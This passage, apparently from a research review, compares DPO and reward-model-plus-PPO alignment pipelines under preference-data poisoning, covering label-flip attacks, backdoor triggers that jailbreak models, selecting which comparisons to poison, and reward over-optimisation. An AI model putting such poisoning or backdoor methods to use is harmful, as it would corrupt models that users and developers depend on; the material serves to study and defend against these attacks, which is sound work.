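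This is consistent with the equivalence of the two pipelines. The theorem assumes that the reward model's outputs are bounded, which developers commonly ensure by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, so the two pipelines do not represent the same set of rewards. *The Importance of Online Data* states that an unbounded reward model would fail in the same way. It also shows that DPO would have the same guarantee as the reward-model pipeline if training could exclude every policy beyond a certain KL divergence from the reference.

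With bounded rewards, the reward-model pipeline needs the data to cover all policies within that KL divergence. DPO needs the data to cover every policy, while the pessimistic pipeline needs it to cover only one comparator policy well.

The paper also tests a practical version of the restriction, which adds a KL penalty to DPO, measured on freshly generated responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Plain DPO therefore drifts further than it needs to. The experiment involved no deliberate corruption, so it does not show whether the drift makes bad comparisons more harmful.

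### Pessimism without a reward model

DPO can also be made pessimistic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping probability on the responses labelled as preferred. The term discourages the policy from moving probability to responses outside the data. They prove that the modified DPO gives the same policies as a reward-model pipeline with a pessimistic reward fit. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy and doesn't require them to cover every other policy. This is the clearest evidence that the advantage in Zhou and colleagues' comparison comes from pessimism and would disappear if both pipelines had it.

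Chen and colleagues model corruption as noise added to the true reward gap of each affected comparison. Their error bound grows with the square root of the average noise size across all comparisons. If a share α of the comparisons each have noise of size s, the bound contains √(αs), so it depends on α in the same way as Zhou and colleagues' result. The bound matches the error rate for clean data only if the total noise grows no faster than the logarithm of the dataset size, so the corrupted share must shrink as the dataset grows. The model excludes an adversary who sets a label with certainty, because that would require infinite noise.

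### The fewest flips that reach a target

An adversary who can only flip labels cannot choose the feature differences, but can choose among many sets of flips that have the same effect. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) bound the smallest number of flips that produces a given target reward in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. The two pipelines have the same exact optima, so this smallest number is the same for both.

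With fixed features, the labels affect the fit only through a weighted sum of the feature differences. That sum has one entry per feature, while the dataset has one label per comparison. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips give the same sum and so the same reward. Let Δ be the list of label changes in some known attack, and let PΔ be the part of it that affects the sum. Kusaka and colleagues prove that any attack with the same effect costs at least

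‖PΔ‖² / (largest entry of PΔ in absolute value)

In simulations, this lower bound and the corresponding upper estimate differed by a factor of three to four. An attacker could use fewer flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

They then applied the idea to an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's responses longer, using three language models trained with DPO. This reduced the number of flips needed by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907, but not on a dataset with fewer comparisons than features. Part of the reduction on the largest dataset made the attack less effective, since responses lengthened less than with the full 5%. The theory also assumes that an attacker can change the share of annotators who prefer a response by any fraction, whereas a real dataset often has only one label per pair.

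Kusaka and colleagues also prove that a richer set of features makes it harder to reach the same target reward, whereas under the dα bound, more features make the worst-case damage larger. These results are compatible because they concern different goals. With more features, an attacker who wants one exact reward function has more conditions to meet, while one who only wants to do damage can pick whichever feature has the fewest honest comparisons.

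### Why an error bound is not a breakdown point

An upper bound on error guarantees that the damage will not exceed a given amount. If the bound at a contamination rate α is below the pass mark of a behavioural test, the policy-level breakdown point must be above α. If the bound is above the pass mark, the policy may still pass.

For realistic model and dataset sizes, Zhou and colleagues' bounds are far above any useful error threshold. Suppose the reward weights have length at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 2 units of reward, and suppose κ and every unspecified constant equal 1. With 4,096 features and 0.5% of labels corrupted, the corruption term for the reward-model pipeline is 64 × 5.1 × 0.07, or about 23. With 42,537 comparisons, the sampling term adds about 100, even if no labels are corrupted. The formulas show what the error depends on, but we can't use them to predict how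 many corrupted labels a particular model will tolerate.

Comparing two upper bounds can give the wrong ranking. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse a defence for DPO that removes the K comparisons whose flips could shift the gradient most. If all feature differences have the maximum length of 2, K flips among N comparisons can shift the average gradient of plain DPO by at most 2βK/N. The closed-form bound for the defended version is about 6βK/N, because it also counts the honest information that the defence discards. By these bounds, the defence looks three times worse than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues caution that their guarantees do not rank methods, and the same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' bounds for the two pipelines.

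A proof that DPO breaks sooner would have to show that, at some contamination rate, an attack can defeat DPO but none can defeat the reward-model pipeline. Nika and colleagues' theorem has the right form to prove the opposite, that the reward-model pipeline breaks sooner, because it gives a lower bound on the poisoned data needed to defeat DPO and an upper bound on the amount needed to defeat a reward model. But with a realistic number of clean comparisons, the lower bound falls to zero, so the theorem doesn't prove this.

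## What could a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage change in practice?

The theorems treat each pipeline as a logistic regression followed by an exact calculation. In practice, both pipelines use large networks to turn responses into rewards, but in different ways. The reward-model pipeline also replaces the exact calculation with a reinforcement learning run that never samples most responses and stops before the optimum. Each difference could make bad comparisons more or less harmful, and researchers have measured few of these effects on deliberately corrupted data.

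### The pull of long responses

In the log-linear setting, a comparison's leverage is the size of its feature difference z. When DPO trains a neural network, the corresponding quantity is

v = ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. A label flip shifts the gradient along v, as *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) also notes, so the length of v determines how hard a wrong label can pull.

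The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, or word fragments, so each gradient in v is also a sum over tokens. A response four times as long has a gradient about twice as large if its tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, and four times as large if they all point the same way. In the 75-of-100 example, an attacker who injects comparisons with four times the usual leverage needs 13 of them to cancel the honest data, instead of 50.

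A reward model usually computes one score per response by multiplying the network's hidden state for the response by a list of weights, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. If developers trained only those weights, the usual rescaling of the hidden state would cap the leverage, regardless of the response's length. But they usually train the whole network, so the gradient runs back through every token and the cap doesn't hold for the other weights.

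Even in DPO, extra leverage helps an attacker only if the poisoned comparisons are longer or more unusual than the honest ones about the same behaviour, because long honest responses have more influence too. The model also quickly learns to predict the label of a high-leverage comparison, and the comparison's influence then fades.

The leverage argument remains a conjecture, because neither of the two results below compares DPO with a reward model trained on the same data. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the DPO gradient that depends on response length. The bound allows long responses to produce larger gradients but does not show that they do. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how much gradient norms vary among comparisons of different difficulty. It attributes the variation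 partly to how well the policy already predicts the label and partly to differences in the log-probability gradients.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that noisy preferences disturb DPO more than PPO. Their analysis assumes that all responses have gradients of similar size, which rules out leverage. The imbalance they find also depends on differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the responses' probabilities but the reward-model loss with respect to the rewards. The DPO loss is balanced too when differentiated with respect to its implicit rewards.

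Ma and colleagues' theorem about noise covers small random errors that average to zero. According to the theorem, after rescaling, these errors raise the variance of PPO-like updates by at least as much as they raise the variance of DPO's. Ma and colleagues take high variance to mean that PPO keeps its updates concentrated on a few responses, but it could equally mean that PPO's updates are noisier.

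A wrong label also affects how a model scores other responses. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit models tended to be more accurate on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better. The researchers' explanation is that explicit models generalise through hidden states, while implicit ones depend more on the particular tokens. In an implicit model, raising the reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

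In DPO, some of the effect of training on a comparison does carry over to other responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single comparison raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses with similar meanings, but hardly changed the probability of unrelated ones. With many comparisons, these side effects interfered with one another.

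This could help or hinder an attacker. Under DPO, the effect of wrong labels may carry over less well from one wording to another, but so may the effect of the honest labels that would correct them. A backdoor trigger is a token-level cue, which DPO might pick up more easily. Razin and colleagues did not train on corrupted data, so both effects are guesses.

### Rewards the policy never encounters

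In the exact solution, the policy follows the reward on every prompt, but a reinforcement learning run optimises an average over its training prompts and the policy's own responses. A poisoned reward model can therefore train a backdoor into the policy directly only if the trigger appears in those prompts and the policy sometimes produces the bad behaviour. Otherwise the error stays in the reward model unless the policy acquires the backdoor by generalising from other prompts.

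Suppose 500 of the training prompts contain the trigger and the policy initially complies with harmful requests 0.1% of the time. If the run samples one response to each prompt, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 responses is harmful. With eight responses to each prompt, the chance of sampling no harmful response falls to about 2%. DPO doesn't depend on sampling a harmful response, because every poisoned comparison already contains one.

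Even so, DPO may learn to rank a behaviour highly without producing it. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). At δ = 1 and β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that started at one in a billion could stay as rare as one in 45,000. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated one. An attacker could face the same obstacle with a behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

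Reinforcement learning can also spread the effects of a corrupted reward model beyond the poisoned comparisons. Once a few harmful samples have scored well, the policy produces more of them, and these also score well. If the reward model generalises the wrong preference to new prompts, reinforcement learning can train the policy to respond harmfully to prompts that no poisoned comparison covered. If the developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons, any triggers in them will also appear during reinforcement learning.

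Limited exposure should therefore protect mainly against backdoors and rare behaviours. It offers little protection against flipped labels on common traits such as length or tone, which come up in almost every sample. There seems to be no direct test of this argument. A good test would keep a poisoned reward model fixed and vary the share of reinforcement learning prompts that contain the trigger.

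### Responses that nobody compared

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data recovers the true preferences only on pairs of responses that annotators compare. Both pipelines extrapolate to all other pairs.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO extrapolates more dangerously. They prove that the policies the reward-model pipeline can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Their example again has a third response that the reference policy never produces, so the reward-model pipeline never produces it either. In the only comparison, the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is minimised whenever the second response has probability zero, so a policy that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90% also minimises it.

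Ma and colleagues object that DPO training would never reach that policy. In their analysis, each step changes a response's probability in proportion to its current probability, so a response that starts at zero stays there. The two results are compatible because the earlier one describes the set of minima, while theirs describes the path that training takes. Neither fits a language model exactly, because it gives every text a nonzero probability.

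Training can raise the probability of a response that nobody compared, as long as that probability starts above zero. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 10%, the rejected one 80% and a third one 10%, and each response has its own parameter. DPO raises the preferred response's parameter and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The third response's probability rises to 15% by the time the other two are equally likely, then falls with more training. A reward model with separate parameters would make the same changes to the first two rewards and leave the third reward at zero, so a reinforcement learning stage that optimized the policy exactly would give the same probabilities.

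When responses share parameters, the gain can be permanent. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a policy that ignores word order and has one probability for each word. Suppose its vocabulary has three words, each response contains two, and "please wait" is preferred to "please go". Training raises the probability of "wait" and lowers that of "go". The result below assumes β = 0.1 and a reference policy that uses all three words equally often.

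| Fitted reward gap | Chance of "please wait" | Chance of "please go" | Chance of "wait wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 0.01% | 90% |

The preferred response becomes rarer than it was at the start, and the policy mostly produces something that nobody compared. A reward model that scored responses by word count, followed by an exact policy stage, would give the same table, so this failure is not peculiar to DPO. A separate reward model helps only if it has better features, so that it can give nonsense such as "wait wait" a low score, or if the policy stage stops early.

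Fisch and colleagues also prove that when each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has more than zero. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while putting almost all its probability on text outside the dataset. β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change where training ends up. They consider finite scores an advantage of an explicit reward model, but on such data the scores stay finite only if developers stop training early or add a penalty.

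Experiments on small artificial problems give conflicting results about how serious this is. Xu and colleagues used eight prompts and eight responses, and left many pairs out of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one omitted response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some omitted responses too highly, but PPO kept them rare, which Xu and colleagues credit to its KL penalty. Ma and colleagues used 20 prompts and 20 responses and hid some prompt-response pairs during training. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden, which shows no clear harm from hiding pairs.

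Neither experiment included false labels. A flipped label could do more damage in a model that extrapolates badly, because its effects would reach responses with no correctly labeled comparisons to counter them. But both pipelines have this weakness, and a reward model's mistakes could be worse on some kinds of response.

### How closely the policy follows the reward

If the reinforcement learning stage stops well short of its optimum, the reward changes the policy less. Suppose a corrupted reward would move the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request from 5 to −5 at the optimum. A run that covers only half that distance ends at 0, so the policy complies half the time instead of almost always. But the same run also learns only half of what it could from the honest comparisons. An undertrained policy can therefore look robust for the same reason as a policy frozen at the reference.

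For small errors in the reward, stopping early seems to keep most of the benefit. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), reinforcement learning typically matches human preferences well only in its early stages and often gets worse afterwards, even as the reward model's scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained policies against an imperfect reward model and judged them with a better one. Beyond some point, more optimisation lowered the scores the better model gave.

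The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model gave much better policies with the penalty than without it, but that the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic.

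Some training methods weaken the penalty during training. In Xu and colleagues' best version of PPO, the reference policy gradually moves toward the policy being trained. If each round reached its exact optimum under the same reward and the next round used the result as its reference, k rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. With 26 flips in the 75-of-100 example, the reward for B is only 0.04 higher than for A. At β = 0.1, one round lowers the chance of choosing A from 50% to 40%, and four rounds lower it to 17%.

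Heavy-tailed reward error poses a different danger. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, these policies may be no more useful than the reference.

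Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t² probability of producing a response with a reward above t. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t can increase its average reward by about 1.

| Reward t | Probability under the reference | New probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.69 |
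| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.000013 | 0.69 |

The more extreme the response, the smaller the KL penalty for the same gain. The measure in the last column, which depends on the squared ratio of the two probabilities, doesn't shrink. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite in cases where a limit on KL divergence may not. In the paper's experiments, which included attacks that searched for token sequences with inflated rewards, limiting Rényi divergence also kept the reward model's scores closer to those of a more reliable reward model.

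Best-of-N sampling carries the same risk. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that the highest of N rewards grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Between N = 4 and N = 1,000, this expression roughly doubles for a bell curve (θ = 2) but grows 25-fold at θ = 0.5.

Ordinary reward models don't seem to have such tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They also searched for sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be about 70 times the gain.

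This is less reassuring against an attacker. Kwa and colleagues tested ordinary reward models, not poisoned ones. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be unrelated to the response's true quality, but a poisoned reward is wrong about the responses the attacker cares about. Such an error doesn't have to be extreme to have an effect, because a low β magnifies it.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists how optimisation amplifies reward error among the field's most important open problems. It isn't yet possible to say in general whether a reinforcement learning stage dampens or magnifies a given amount of corruption.

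### A reward model without reinforcement learning

Some methods fit a reward model but then train the policy without reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the two effects. Fisch and colleagues call theirs reward-model distillation. It trains the policy so that its implicit reward gap matches the reward model's, by minimising

(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))²

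If the data cover every response, the minimum is the policy that exact reinforcement learning on the fitted reward r̂ would produce.

Distillation replaces each yes-or-no label with the reward model's estimate, which draws on all the comparisons. In the version of the 75-of-100 example with private features, long DPO training would fit the 25 minority labels too, while distillation from a reward model whose training stopped early trains the policy to favour A-type responses on those 25 prompts as well. After 26 flips, though, the reward model slightly favours B-type responses on all 100 prompts, and distillation trains the policy to do the same, even on the 49 prompts whose labels still favour A. Distillation therefore filters out scattered errors but does not raise the number of flips that reverses the ranking.

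Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of online posts. They relabelled the comparisons with a reward model that they treated as the truth, then built training sets in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. When it was preferred at most half the time, all the distilled policies scored higher than DPO on the true reward, and the best used several reward models with different length biases. When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. A pessimistic version of DPO without a reward model had no such advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from the reward model.

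The team skewed the choice of comparisons in this experiment, but every label was correct by the standard they used. On an ordinary helpfulness dataset, distillation from several reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of head-to-head comparisons and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, each winning 48.2%.

A separate reward model also lets the developer restrict the form of the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the true reward. With n clean comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model limited to k features has an error of about k · log(d)/n. For 4,096 features, 10 of them relevant, and 42,537 comparisons, these expressions equal about 0.096 and 0.002. Limiting the features might also make the reward model ignore many planted comparisons about irrelevant ones, but the theorem doesn't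 cover corruption, and ordinary reward models have no such limit.

Xu and colleagues tried another hybrid, iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labeled responses. The trained policy then becomes the reference for the next round. They ran it on a safety dataset with Llama-2-7B, starting from a version already trained to imitate safe answers.

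| Training method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original comparisons | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Iterative DPO, the hybrid method, matched PPO on safety without any reinforcement learning, but it was much less helpful. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, as measured by an outside reward model. Iterative DPO therefore closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

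This suggests that much of PPO's advantage doesn't come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. But iterative DPO changes both the responses and the source of the labels, so the experiment can't show how much the reward model contributes. Shi and colleagues prove that new responses alone can help. If the reward model and the policy are equally limited, DPO on new responses with labels that reflect true preferences can beat both standard pipelines.

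PPO can also far outperform DPO when the labels are almost perfect. In Xu and colleagues' hardest programming benchmark, test suites determined which programs were correct, so the labels had little noise. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems. PPO raised that to 22.4%, whereas iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to zero. PPO could therefore beat DPO on corrupted comparisons for reasons other than the corruption. Researchers can attribute the gap to corruption only if they also measure both methods on clean data.

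## Does 0.5 percent against 4 percent show that DPO breaks sooner?

The gap between 0.5% and 4% mostly reflects how the attackers chose which comparisons to corrupt. The 0.5% comes from an attack on DPO that picked its targets with a model trained on the clean data. The 4% comes from another team's experiments with PPO, in which most of the poisons were random. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned DPO's data at random, they also needed about 4% to 5%. A later experiment found DPO easier to backdoor with random poisons, but it trained the two pipelines differently.

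### How 212 comparisons compromised DPO

In a study first posted in 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO on the 42,537 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They tested both backdoors and plain label flips.

They chose which comparisons to poison at random or by what they call the DPO score, which is the gap between the implicit rewards that a DPO policy trained on the clean data gives the preferred and rejected responses. They poisoned the pairs with the largest gaps, whose labels the clean model predicts most confidently. Every pair has the same weight when DPO training begins, but a flipped label on one of these pairs gains weight as the policy learns the correct preferences from the rest of the data. Choosing by gradient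 direction worked better than choosing at random but less well than using the score, and spreading the poisoned pairs over more topics didn't help.

GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average ratings for backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Share poisoned | Random, 2 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
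|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, 212 selected poisons (0.5% of the data) did about as much harm as roughly 1,700 random ones (4%), with ratings of 3.42 and 3.43. Random poisons did no more harm at 0.5% than at 0.1%. The ratings are noisy, since the random attack apparently got weaker between 4% and 5%, but the effect of selection at 0.5% is more than twice the size of that drop.

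The 0.5% figure depends on long training. After two epochs, the selected attack at that rate had hardly moved the rating. The figure also depends on which rating counts as failure. If a model fails once its average rating reaches 3, the selected attack succeeds at 0.5% after five epochs. If the threshold is 4, which GPT-4's instructions define as explicitly prohibited content, the same attack succeeds at 4% but not at 1%.

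The other two models suggest a smaller advantage for selection. Pathmanathan and colleagues also scored answers with a reward model trained on clean data, and measured how much more harmful the answers became when the trigger was present. After five epochs they found:

| Model | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
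| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

By this measure, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data had less effect than poisoning a random 4% on all three models, and only about half as much on Mistral and Gemma. Attackers had to poison about 1% of the data, again selected, to match or beat the random 4%. Selection therefore reduced the amount of poison needed by a factor of about four. The factor of eight appears only in GPT-4's ratings of Llama.

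To select comparisons, the attacker also needs the whole dataset and a good idea of which model the developer will train, because the highest-scoring comparisons differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%, though that is far more than chance, and Llama shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack needed much more data. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. The ratio is the same in the 75-of-100 example, where either 25 well-chosen flips or a random flip rate of 50% reduces the reward gap to zero. So the 0.5% figure applies only to backdoors and doesn't measure how many ordinary wrong labels DPO can tolerate.

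### Where the 4% comes from

The 4% figure for PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr, who trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same Anthropic data. They put the rate at which the policy fails at 5% or more for a backdoor that works on any harmful request, and at 3% under two easier conditions, rather than at 4%. They report that at 4% the trigger almost completely reversed the reward model's judgements, but the sample answers they print from policies trained at that rate are still harmless.

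They tested each reward model on held-out pairs of responses with the trigger added to the prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scored the safer response higher. In the column for selected poisons, the attacker chose the pairs with the largest reward gap according to a clean reward model.

| Share poisoned | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 13B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | 76.3% |
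| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A 7B model that reversed all its clean judgements would score about 27%, so the reversal was nearly complete by 5% poisoning. Without the trigger, poisoning hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at 73–75% for the 7B models and 75–77% for the 13B models.

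The 0.5% row matters most for the comparison with DPO. With 212 random poisons, the reward model already scored the more harmful response higher in most of the triggered pairs. If breakdown means that the fitted model ranks most held-out pairs wrongly, the reward model broke at 0.5% or less, even though the poisons were not specially selected. The higher figure for PPO comes entirely from the next stage, in which the policy learns from the reward.

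The backdoor needed a higher poisoning rate to survive that stage. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models, generated answers to 224 test prompts, and scored them with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at 5% and was stronger at 10%. At 3%, it appeared if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, although it was weaker than at 5%. It also appeared at 3% if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor hardly worked on other topics.

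The team reused the comparison prompts, including those with triggers, in the PPO stage. Raising the contamination rate from 1% to 5% therefore increased the number of triggered prompts in PPO from about 425 to about 2,100, as well as making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements. The 5% threshold thus partly reflects how often the trigger appeared during PPO training. A developer who used separate prompts for the two stages might well find a different threshold with the same reward model.

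Rando and Tramèr measured something different from Pathmanathan and colleagues. The PPO policies trained for one epoch in the main experiments, while the DPO policy reached its 0.5 percent figure after five. Success for PPO meant a visible drop in a clean reward model's scores, but for DPO it meant a rise in GPT-4's rating to the level that random poisons reached at 4 percent.

### Selection against a reward model

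Rando and Tramèr tried a selection rule that closely resembles the DPO score. Both methods rank comparisons by how strongly a clean model prefers the right response, then poison the highest-ranked ones. Against the reward model, the rule did worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate, better at 3%, and about the same at higher rates. Rando and Tramèr tested it on a full pipeline only at 3%, and do not list it among the changes that made the attack succeed at that rate.

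Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two stages makes PPO robust to efficient attacks. Their results give this some support, because similar rules for choosing which examples to poison helped a great deal against DPO and little against PPO. But they tested only one such rule against PPO, and measured its effect on the policy at only one poisoning rate. That rule also uses only the reward model, which random poisons had already reversed at 0.5%. If the obstacle lies in the reinforcement learning stage, a rule based only on the reward model is unlikely to remove it. They leave the search for an efficient attack on PPO to future work.

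They also do not report the simplest test of their explanation, which is to train a reward model on the 212 comparisons chosen for DPO and then run PPO against it. If the two pipelines were the same estimator, those comparisons would compromise both policies. If PPO withstood them with the same β and comparable training, that would be good evidence that the second stage protects the policy from this attack.

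### Two ceilings don't make a ranking

A successful attack only puts a ceiling on the policy-level breakdown point. With each study's own test and training settings, the results amount to

BP_DPO ≤ 0.5% and BP_PPO ≤ 3%

Both figures are compatible with true breakdown points of 0.4% for DPO and 0.1% for PPO. To prove that DPO breaks sooner, someone would have to show that no attack on the PPO pipeline succeeds at 0.5%, and failed attacks are not enough to show this.

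A ceiling also depends on how hard people have tried to break the method. If Pathmanathan's team had tested only random poisoning, their lowest ceiling would have been about 4%, and the two pipelines would have looked alike. Adding a selection rule lowered the ceiling without making DPO more fragile. Similarly, in computer security, the system that attracts the cleverest attacks often has the worst record.

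Random poisoning allows a fairer comparison. It is a single, fully specified attack, so both its successes and its failures help locate its threshold. If it fails at 3%, that is evidence that the threshold is higher. This threshold is relevant to an attacker who can't see the rest of the dataset, such as an ordinary annotator, but it is not a breakdown point.

On this measure, Pathmanathan and colleagues found no disadvantage for DPO. They write that random backdoor poisons affected both methods at around 4% to 5%. They also compared the two pipelines with 10% random poisons and β = 0.1, and the clean reward model's scores were similar. But 10% is about twice the threshold they give for either method, so this comparison could easily have missed a difference between the thresholds.

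To make that run fair, they trained DPO for two epochs, because the other pipeline spent one epoch on the reward model and another on PPO. But after two epochs, 0.5% selected poisons had barely changed GPT-4's rating of Llama. If we match the training their way, those ratings no longer support the 0.5% figure for Llama. Gemma is a partial exception, since the clean reward model already scored it as clearly more harmful after two epochs at that rate.

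The AAAI conference version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeats the contrast between 0.5% and 4% but omits the sentence about random poisoning affecting both methods alike. The side-by-side run appears only in the preprint's appendix. Someone who reads only the conference paper will probably get a stronger impression of DPO's weakness than the experiments support.

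### Studies that attack both pipelines

Most later work doesn't fill the gap. Baumann, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods, but compared the results with earlier findings. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional language instead of a fixed string as its trigger, and tests it under both DPO and PPO at rates from 1% to 10%. It mainly compares kinds of trigger, so it isn't designed to show which pipeline fails first.

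Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched test in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on Anthropic's harmlessness data, either with DPO or with a reward model followed by PPO. They chose the poisoned examples at random, used the same trigger sentence in both pipelines, and counted how often the final model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. Prompts with the trigger also appeared in the reinforcement learning stage, as in the earlier work on PPO.

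When only the preference data was poisoned, DPO broke at a low poisoning rate. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, complied with 92.8% of triggered requests when 1.5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and with every triggered request at 2%. PPO with a poisoned reward model produced almost no compliance even at 5%.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced that PPO result. A caption attributes it to Qwen3 1.7B, but the same plot apparently shows a combined attack succeeding, and according to the text, that attack failed entirely on Qwen3 1.7B. The result probably comes from a larger model, so it may not be directly comparable with DPO's 92.8%.

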